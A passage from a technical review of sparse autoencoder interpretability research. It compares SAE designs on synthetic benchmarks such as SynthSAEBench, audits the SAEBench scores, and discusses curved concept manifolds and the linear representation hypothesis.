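| $\beta = 0$ (an ordinary SAE) | Negative | Absorption |
| $\beta = 0.25$ | Close to zero | Almost none |
| Inner latent trained only on the inner loss | Positive | Hedging |

The calculation for a single tied latent without biases gives the size of the hedging. With three children at these rates, the squared error is lowest when the latent contains each child at about 0.17 times the parent's weight. Absorption shifts the encoder in the opposite direction, so the two errors roughly cancel at the right $\beta$.

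The cancellation works this well because the three children are equally common. When Chanin and colleagues made the children appear in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's appearances, no single $\beta$ worked for all three. The best value they found by hand was 0.17, which left slight absorption of the rarest child and slight hedging of the most common one. They suggest that a separate coefficient for each latent might do better.

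Chanin and colleagues then trained SAEs with five levels, from 128 to 32,768 latents, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They set each level's loss weight to a fixed fraction of the next wider level's. With a fraction of about 0.75, which gives the innermost level about a third of the outermost level's weight, the SAE did better than both an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE on sparse probing, feature splitting and targeted probe perturbation, and it kept absorption low. Spurious correlation removal was better at higher fractions, although it and targeted probe perturbation are both deletion-based scores and should measure the same thing. The researchers couldn't fully explain the disagreement, but a later audit of these scores helps to explain it.

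### A benchmark with 16,384 features

Small tests are useful for studying one failure at a time, but each research team builds its own, so their results are hard to compare. *SynthSAEBench*, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, is an attempt at a common standard. It provides a fixed generator with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, of which about 34 are active on a typical input. Firing rates range from 40% for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest. About two thirds of the features (10,880) belong to 128 trees, in which a child can fire only with its parent and at most one child of each parent can fire at a time. Child features also fire more strongly when their parent fires more strongly, and weak random correlations link features across the whole set.

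SAEs for language models probably have fewer latents than there are features to learn. The recommended SAE therefore has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, which makes hedging part of the test.

The benchmark's overlap measure, introduced earlier, averages each feature's largest similarity with any other feature. It is zero for the orthogonal features in the small tests and about 0.15 here. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would overlap by about as much. (They also give the approximation $\sqrt{\ln N / D}$ for $N$ features in $D$ dimensions, but this comes to 0.11 for the benchmark. Using $2 \ln N$ in place of $\ln N$ gives 0.16, which is closer.)

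This measure doesn't account for how many features are active at once. By the interference formula from the previous section, 34 active features in 768 dimensions give a typical error of 21% of a feature's strength, compared with 29% for Gemma-2-2B with 200 active features. So the benchmark may be easier than a real model in this respect, even if its features overlap just as much.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs on 200 million samples each, with five training runs per setting. The table gives the averages at two values of L0.

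| Design | F1, L0 = 25 | MCC, L0 = 25 | Explained variance, L0 = 25 | F1, L0 = 20 | MCC, L0 = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.879 | 0.793 | 0.779 | 0.860 | 0.746 |
| JumpReLU | 0.732 | 0.753 | 0.795 | 0.824 | 0.743 |
| BatchTopK | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.792 | 0.818 | 0.753 |
| L1 | 0.556 | 0.604 | 0.765 | 0.578 | 0.583 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.446 | 0.693 | 0.835 | 0.444 | 0.675 |

Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best at an L0 of 25, although they explained less of the variance than three of the other designs. Matching Pursuit SAEs, described below, explained the most variance and had the lowest F1. The L1 SAEs did badly on both reconstruction and recovery, so worse reconstruction doesn't always come with better recovery.

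The Matryoshka SAEs' lead in F1 over JumpReLU depends on L0. It is 0.147 at an L0 of 25 but only 0.036 at 20, where BatchTopK has the higher MCC. If each design uses whichever of the two settings gives it the better F1, the lead is 0.055. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the Matryoshka SAEs' decline at low L0 to latents that almost never fire, which a modified auxiliary loss reduced but didn't eliminate.

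JumpReLU and BatchTopK were nearly equal on every score, as they tend to be on language models. At an L0 of 25, the standard deviation of F1 across runs was below 0.005 for every design, so even small gaps between designs are probably real on this dataset.

The trade-off between precision and recall arises partly because an SAE's L0 can differ from the number of active features. On average, about 25 of the 4,096 most common features are active. If an SAE's latents track those features, then at an L0 of 45, at least 20 of the 45 active latents must be false positives on average. At an L0 of 15, the SAE must miss at least 10 of the 25 active features on average.

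Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how well the features can be detected by training a supervised probe for each of the 4,096 most common ones, using labels for when the feature fires. The probes had an average F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. Each probe compares a weighted sum of the activation's entries with a threshold, much as a JumpReLU latent does. An SAE encoder with the right weights could therefore detect these features about as well as the probes. This suggests that most of the shortfall comes from what SAEs learn without labels, and that the limits of a one-step encoder, described in the previous section, matter less here.

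### Matching Pursuit SAEs

An ordinary encoder computes all its latents at once. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, replaced it with a search that picks latents one at a time, based on an older algorithm called matching pursuit. The search starts with the whole activation as the residual, $r_0 = x$. At each step it picks the latent $l_t$ whose direction has the largest dot product with the residual, then subtracts the part of the residual that lies along that direction:

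$$l_t = \arg\max_i \; w_i \cdot r_t, \qquad r_{t+1} = r_t - (w_{l_t} \cdot r_t)\, w_{l_t}.$$

After $k$ steps, the amounts subtracted are the latents' activations, and whatever remains is the reconstruction error.

On orthogonal features, the search gives the same result as the ground-truth SAE if its latents have the true directions. For the earlier sample, $x = 1.2 f_1 + 0.8 f_3$, the first step picks feature 1 and removes $1.2 f_1$, the second removes $0.8 f_3$, and nothing remains. If the directions overlap, the search may have an advantage, because removing a strong feature also removes the false signals it causes along other directions.

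A Matching Pursuit SAE can use the overlap between features to reconstruct inputs without finding the features themselves. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions in their benchmark from 256 to 1,536, keeping the 16,384 features and an L0 of 25. With fewer dimensions, and so more overlap, the Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance even though their F1 and MCC got worse, while the other designs explained less.

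The earlier grouping argument for random directions shows how this can happen. With 4,096 random directions, 25 picks remove about half of an activation's squared length in 256 dimensions, a fifth in 768 and a tenth in 1,536. In a crowded space, some latent always happens to point towards the residual, whether or not its feature is present. An ordinary encoder is less prone to selecting latents this way because it doesn't receive the residual as input.

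These results are for SAEs trained with the search. They don't rule out using the search to read a decoder that another method has trained well.

Costa and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite ranking on an artificial dataset. It had 20 concepts, including 11 parents, three of which had three children each. Directions at different levels of the hierarchy were perpendicular, while those at the same level could overlap, which they call conditional orthogonality. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs showed absorption. Matryoshka SAEs preserved the hierarchy but gave sibling features spurious negative overlaps. Only the Matching Pursuit SAE recovered the structure within and between levels, as long as the overlap within a level was low or moderate.

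The two rankings are compatible because the datasets favor different search behavior. After each step of the search, the residual is exactly perpendicular to the latent just picked. So once the search has removed a parent, it looks for a child at a right angle to the parent, which is where this dataset puts it. With only 20 concepts, there are also few chance matches to exploit. The scoring differs too. Costa and colleagues compared the pattern of similarities between directions and didn't measure whether latents fire at the right times. They say they intended the design as an SAE whose assumptions suit a particular kind of structure, not as a generally superior one.

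The *SynthSAEBench* result weakens another argument by Costa and colleagues. On four vision models, Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance than other designs at the same sparsity, which Costa and colleagues take as indirect evidence that these SAEs find features ordinary encoders can't reach. But the benchmark shows that a Matching Pursuit SAE can reconstruct better while recovering features worse. They also found that the design learns latents that overlap more overall, but picks ones that overlap less for any given input. This doesn't show whether the SAEs find such features, since the search would tend to produce the same pattern even if they didn't.

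### Does the ranking hold for other data?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied the correlations, the firing rates, the spread of strengths and the depth of the hierarchy. In general, Matryoshka SAEs still had the best recovery, and Matching Pursuit SAEs still had the best reconstruction.

The clearest exception came when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the strengths of each feature more widely. The average strength of a feature in the benchmark is between 4 and 5, and they raised the standard deviation from 0.5 to as much as 10. At high values, L1 SAEs had the best MCC of all five designs, although they have the worst in the standard version. The researchers don't know why. F1 fell for every design, probably because weak firings are hard to tell from interference. MCC rose, perhaps because occasional very strong firings make a feature's direction easier to learn. Nobody has measured how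 widely the strengths of a language model's true features vary, so we can't say which version is more realistic.

Hierarchy may also contribute to the Matryoshka SAEs' lead, since they are meant for hierarchical features and two thirds of the benchmark's features are in trees. The published variations include a deeper hierarchy but not a flat one, so it is unclear how much of the lead would remain without trees. In the flat, heavily overlapping test with 3,200 features, Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none of the features, while a plain TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them. *SynthSAEBench* has no results for plain TopK, so the two tests don't show how it would compare on hierarchical data.

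### Checking the scores used on language models

Researchers can also use artificial features to test the scores they rely on when they don't know the true features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, published in May 2026, Chanin built artificial versions of three kinds of score from the *SAEBench* suite. Chanin took 35 SAEs trained on *SynthSAEBench*, which covered the five designs at seven values of L0, and added a perfect SAE for comparison. The perfect SAE has the true directions of the 4,096 most common features and outputs their exact strengths.

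One of the three scores is sparse probing, described earlier. The other two involve deleting latents:

- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier on data in which two attributes always go together, such as a person's profession and gender. It then deletes the $N$ latents most associated with the unwanted attribute and measures how much of the classifier's bias disappears.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains classifiers for several related classes, such as different professions. It deletes the $N$ latents that matter most to one classifier and checks whether that classifier gets worse while the others don't.

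In the artificial versions, features take the place of professions and genders. Chanin then compared each score's ranking of the SAEs with the rankings by MCC and F1. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are in the same order, and −1 means they are in reverse order.

| Score | Latents used or deleted | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing for single features | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
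| Probing for combinations of features | 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Probing did best, especially for concepts made of two or three features, which may resemble human labels more than single features do. But its scores hit a ceiling when the task was to detect a single feature with 16 latents. Almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99, although their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

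TPP had no relation to MCC at its usual setting of 10 latents. It correlated better (0.42) when the classes were rare features outside the 4,096 that the SAEs should represent, although a good metric shouldn't depend on the SAE's quality for those features. SCR ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones even at 10 latents, where it otherwise looks acceptable. Its correlation with MCC also ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 when Chanin changed the firing rates or the spread of strengths in the generator. Both scores can also fall as an SAE trains for longer. For these reasons, Chanin recommended against using either.

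The evidence against TPP and SCR is stronger than the evidence for probing. The 35 SAEs differ a great deal, from L1 to Matryoshka, so a score could rank them fairly well and still fail to distinguish two close variants of one design. This happened in the earlier comparison of four variants on Gemma-2-2B.

*OrtSAE* reports a 6% improvement on SCR, but the audit makes this weak evidence for the design. The TPP results in favour of reweighted Matryoshka SAEs are weak evidence for the same reason. The unexplained disagreement between TPP and SCR is less puzzling if neither score is reliable. The gains on probing are better evidence. The audit doesn't affect the absorption results, because Chanin left out the absorption score on the grounds that it diagnoses one failure and doesn't measure overall quality.

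Chanin took a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B and shuffled its decoder directions, so that each latent wrote the wrong direction into the reconstruction. Its probing accuracy barely moved, from 0.858 to 0.857, and its automated interpretation score stayed at 0.790, because both depend only on when latents fire. TPP and SCR dropped to about zero. The SAE also lost most of its advantage over random weights on RAVEL, which tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about an entity, such as a city's country, without altering others. Because Chanin rejected TPP and SCR, RAVEL is the only remaining score that the shuffle clearly lowered. But RAVEL can only be run on a real language model, so artificial activations can't be used to test whether it tracks the recovery of true features.

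## What a toy result says about a language model

A language model probably contains all the difficulties that the orthogonal test leaves out. Chanin therefore concludes that if SAEs can't handle easy examples without superposition, there is little reason to trust what they find in a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call *SynthSAEBench* a lower-bound test for the same reason. Passing such a test is much weaker evidence than failing it, because an SAE can handle the easy case and still fail on the hard one.

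However, the argument from failure is incomplete, because a failure in a toy test carries over to a language model only if its cause is also present there.

### When a failure carries over

Absorption requires a hierarchy and pressure towards sparsity. Language is full of hierarchies, and the first-letter tests found latents with the predicted kind of gap. Hedging requires correlated features and too few latents, and the hedging-degree measurements on narrow SAEs fit that explanation. The probing results on Gemma give some support to the claim about low L0. But the combination latents in the eight-latent test require spare latents, so this failure is weak evidence about SAEs for large language models. In each case, the toy test suggested a failure to look for, but only measurements on a language model could show whether it occurred there.

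According to the comment on *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a toy test with too much symmetry can also mislead by letting a method pass when it shouldn't. Tying the encoder to the decoder appears to cure absorption when nothing in the data gives an untied SAE an advantage, but tied SAEs later had problems on Gemma.

Symmetry can cause undeserved failures too. Suppose an SAE has a single latent for two orthogonal features that fire independently at strength 1, with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$. If the latent's decoder direction makes an angle $\theta$ with $f_1$, only the constant bias can represent the part of the activation at right angles to it. The lowest possible squared error is the variance of that part:

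$$p_1(1-p_1)\sin^2\theta + p_2(1-p_2)\cos^2\theta.$$

If the two features are equally common, this is the same at every angle, and reconstruction gives the SAE no reason to prefer a true feature to a mixture. In the hedging test with independent features, the firing rates were 25% and 20%. The error is then 0.16 along $f_1$ and about 0.19 along $f_2$, so the SAE has a reason to learn feature 1. An SAE that mixed two equally common features would have failed because of a coincidence that real features are unlikely to share. (An L1 penalty would also break the tie.)

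We can check whether artificial data is a fair stand-in for a language model by seeing whether it reproduces behaviour already known from language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso count five *SynthSAEBench* results that match such behaviour, including that Matryoshka SAEs learn good latents despite poor reconstruction. They conclude that performance on the benchmark transfers to language models. That conclusion is a little strong, because the similarities are broad and researchers knew about them in advance, and two datasets can produce the same pattern for different reasons. Still, the benchmark would be much less believable if it had reproduced none of the five results.

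### Features that aren't single directions

All the tests described so far build activations from single directions. The circle of weekdays mentioned earlier, which Engels and colleagues (2025) found in language models, doesn't fit that pattern. In an idealised version, day $k$ (with Monday as 0) sits at

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

in a plane inside activation space. Sunday is then next to Monday, as it should be. No single direction can represent this, because moving along a line never brings you back to where you started.

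An SAE could reconstruct the seven days exactly in at least two ways. It could use four latents, for the positive and negative halves of each axis in the plane, with an average of 1.86 active and an average L1 of 1.27. Or it could use seven latents, one per day, with one active at a time and an L1 of 1. Sparsity favours the second solution if the SAE has enough latents. Someone inspecting those latents would see seven separate features, with a cosine similarity of 0.62 between neighbouring days, and might never notice that the days form a circle. It is hard to say whether this SAE has failed, since each latent has a clear meaning.

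In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for more of these shapes, which they call manifolds. They gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences that varied one concept at a time and examined the activations at layer 19. Days formed a circle, years a helix and colours a curved surface, while ages and temperatures lay roughly along lines. Moving an activation gradually from one day to the next also changed the model's predictions smoothly. This smooth change is weak evidence for a circle, and the arrangement of the points is better evidence, because blending any two directions would probably shift the predictions gradually too.

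Bhalla and colleagues say that an SAE captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of latents reconstructs every point on it. The group can have no more latents than the number of dimensions of the flat space the manifold lies in, so a circle gets two. They describe two ways an SAE can fall short. In shattering, different latents cover different regions with little overlap. In dilution, many partly redundant latents fire together.

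To see when SAEs capture, shatter or dilute a manifold, they built a benchmark of 48 known manifolds: six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls (rolled-up sheets), helices, disks and line segments. Each sample is the sum of four points in 128 dimensions, one from each of four randomly chosen manifolds. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, of which between 3 and 25 were active at a time. The SAEs captured the manifolds best with about four active latents. With fewer, they shattered the manifolds, and with many more, they diluted them.

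It is puzzling that the peak is at four active latents. A circle needs two active latents and a torus needs four. Four randomly chosen manifolds need 10.5 on average, so four active latents can't fully capture them all. The peak is probably just the best of the settings tried. When Bhalla and colleagues analysed which latents fire together, the groups were cleanest with roughly 8 to 16 active latents, which is more consistent with the 10.5 average.

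By my count, the benchmark's 48 manifolds need only about 126 dimensions in total, so they would fit into 128 dimensions at right angles to one another. Bhalla and colleagues placed them at random, so they overlap. Repeating the benchmark with perpendicular manifolds would extend the orthogonal test to curved features and show whether curvature alone is enough to prevent capture.

On Llama, none of the five SAE designs they trained captured the manifolds compactly. Reconstruction kept improving as they added latents well beyond the number of dimensions, which they classify as dilution. Among the latents for calendar years, some responded to the last digit and others to the decade. Decoder directions matched poorly across SAEs, but the layout of any particular manifold was very similar. Two SAEs can therefore differ in their individual latents and still contain much the same information.

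### How close to orthogonal can the features get?

Tests on orthogonal features would be more relevant to a language model if its own features were nearly orthogonal. *Superposition Without Interference* tested how close to orthogonal training can make them. The researchers fine-tuned a TopK SAE with 65,536 latents, 20 active at a time, on maths problems, using the overlap penalty described earlier. They then froze the decoder, inserted the SAE halfway through Gemma 2 2B so that all information had to pass through it, and fine-tuned the language model around it.

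The decoder directions overlapped most when there was no penalty, so they don't become orthogonal by themselves. They also can't become exactly orthogonal, because the Welch bound requires 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions to have a typical overlap of at least 0.0205. Random directions have a typical overlap of 0.0208, so learned directions that overlapped no more than random ones would be about as close to orthogonal as possible.

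Low overlap also helps to make a sparse description unique. If the largest overlap between any two directions is $\mu$, a classical theorem guarantees uniqueness when the number of active features is below

$$\tfrac12\left(1 + \tfrac1\mu\right).$$

At the Welch bound, this allows up to 24 active features, just above the SAE's 20. In practice, some pairs will overlap much more than the typical pair, so the guarantee probably doesn't apply.

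The penalty seemed to do little harm. Accuracy on a test of grade-school maths didn't change significantly, and neither did a measure of how well descriptions of the latents matched the text that activated them. Edits also became more reliable. In 3,960 trials, the researchers replaced the latent for one first name with the latent for another. The new name appeared in the answer 74.9% of the time with the strongest penalty and 62.2% without a penalty.

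Other results were less clear. An ideal edit would change only the name, so the researchers measured how much of the original answer each edit preserved. The score was 0.773 with the strongest penalty and 0.763 with none, but 0.746 and 0.730 with the two weaker penalties. The comparison also covers a narrow range of tasks, and the SAE without a penalty was inserted and fine-tuned in the same way. The experiment shows that a language model can adapt to nearly orthogonal features for maths problems, but not how the features of an unmodified model are arranged.

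### SAEs with random parts

Without known features, researchers have to judge an SAE by indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested those scores by training SAEs that couldn't learn properly. In one version they froze the decoder at random directions, and in another they froze the encoder. In a third, they let the decoder learn but kept each direction's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

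| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Causal editing is the RAVEL score described earlier. The best restricted SAE scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained one (the main text gives 0.88).

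The paper's summary says that these baselines "match" trained SAEs, scoring 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on editing, while trained SAEs score 0.72 on both. But the two baseline scores come from different baselines, and no single baseline did that well on both tasks. Across two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, so training does help, though often by surprisingly little.

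The baseline that did best on editing is also less random than it sounds. A decoder direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point $r$ can be written as $0.8r + 0.6u$, where $u$ can be any direction perpendicular to $r$. In thousands of dimensions, almost any feature is nearly perpendicular to $r$, so training can give the latent a similarity of about 0.6 with any such feature, compared with about 0.02 typically for two random directions. The encoder is trained without this constraint.

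The editing score is also hard to interpret because it averages whether the targeted fact changed and whether other facts stayed the same. An edit that does nothing should therefore score about 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, one SAE with a frozen decoder explained none of the variance and was no better than chance at probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing. A fully trained SAE of the same design scored 0.527. The score of 0.72 on Gemma is more meaningful, but an SAE whose decoder was kept near random also reached it.

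These results make it more valuable to test SAEs on data whose true features are known. If a latent can reach a similarity of only about 0.6 with its feature, a recovery test on artificial data would give it a much lower score than a correct latent. The editing score did not distinguish the two SAEs. Reconstruction has a similar weakness during training. In one JumpReLU SAE, explained variance had reached 0.80 after 5% of training, when most decoder directions were still close to their random starting points, and it was 0.86 at the end.

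TopK SAEs recovered nearly all the features in the simpler version of the artificial test. On Gemma, however, the TopK baselines with random parts again scored close to the trained SAE, so Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the earlier success was an artefact of the simplified data. That may be true, but their evidence doesn't support it. If the scores can't distinguish good features from partly random ones, they can't show that TopK failed to find good features on Gemma.

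However, TopK's advantage doesn't seem to depend on having independent features. They also trained the same four designs on the *SynthSAEBench* data, which has correlations and hierarchies, and TopK again recovered the features best. With 20 active latents, its mean max cosine similarity was 0.64, compared with 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. These numbers aren't directly comparable with the benchmark's published results, because they used the training settings from their own test and a different score.

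### Is training or the linear hypothesis the main problem?

There are two broad explanations for SAEs' disappointing results on language models. Training may fail to find linear features that exist, or the model's features may not be single directions.

The first explanation has strong support from artificial data. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) built activations with more features than dimensions, then tested SAEs on combinations of features that never appeared together in training. They compared the SAEs with FISTA, an algorithm that searches for the best sparse description of each input separately. FISTA recovered the features almost perfectly at every size tested when it was given the true directions, but did badly when it was given the directions an SAE had learned. Most of the SAEs' failure therefore came from wrong decoder directions, which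 a better encoder wouldn't have fixed. An older dictionary learning method found better directions in small problems but also failed in large ones.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also argue that features can be present in linear form even when no linear readout can recover them. Suppose a model has a million features, of which 100 are active at once. By their estimate, a nonlinear search needs about 920 dimensions to recover them and a linear readout needs about 20,000. A typical language model has around 4,000. Both estimates are rough because they leave out constant factors, but the gap between them is large. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence against the linear hypothesis.

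The results on language models are encouraging but less direct. A method that searches separately for each input, using a learned dictionary, beat TopK SAEs on all eight probing datasets for Gemma-2-2B. This shows that the method extracts more usable information, but it may do so without finding the model's own features.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) trained SAEs with an added loss that tied latents to chosen concepts, such as "actor" appearing as the subject of a sentence. These SAEs reconstructed the activations well, and their latents tracked the chosen concepts. An SAE can therefore represent such concepts in a language model, at least when the training loss specifies them. This suggests ordinary training is part of the problem, although concepts that researchers can list in advance may be unusually easy to represent as directions.

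The theory from Cui and colleagues also supports this side. But experiments on artificial linear data can't show whether a language model's features are linear. FISTA succeeds with the true directions because the experimenters built the data from them.

The case for the second explanation is based on the shapes that Bhalla and colleagues found. They argue that curved features could explain why SAEs trained from different starting points learn different latents, and why steering with one latent often works badly. If a latent covers one small part of a curve, pushing an activation along the latent's direction moves the activation off the curve. The Kempner Institute's *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* makes the related argument that each SAE design assumes a particular geometry, so switching designs can reveal some concepts and hide others.

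We don't know how much of a language model's activity is curved this way. Bhalla and colleagues chose concepts that vary continuously or in cycles, the kinds most likely to form curves. Their benchmark shows that the number of active latents affects capture, so poor training settings could explain some of the dilution on Llama. Absorption and hedging could also contribute.

The blog post *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* takes both explanations seriously. It suggests that SAEs might start working once researchers find a better model of how concepts are represented, but it favors putting more effort into engineering, such as using earlier tokens to decide which latents should fire. It also mentions that Lee Sharkey's group gave up on SAEs for theoretical reasons and now tries to decompose a network's weights instead of its activations.

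Bhalla and colleagues' data could help separate the two explanations. Ages and temperatures lie roughly along lines in Llama, so a latent or two should be enough for each. If the SAEs use as many latents for these concepts as for days and colours, curvature can't be the main cause of the dilution. If they represent the lines with few latents and do badly only on the curves, the linear hypothesis is the more likely cause. An average over all the shapes can't distinguish these cases.
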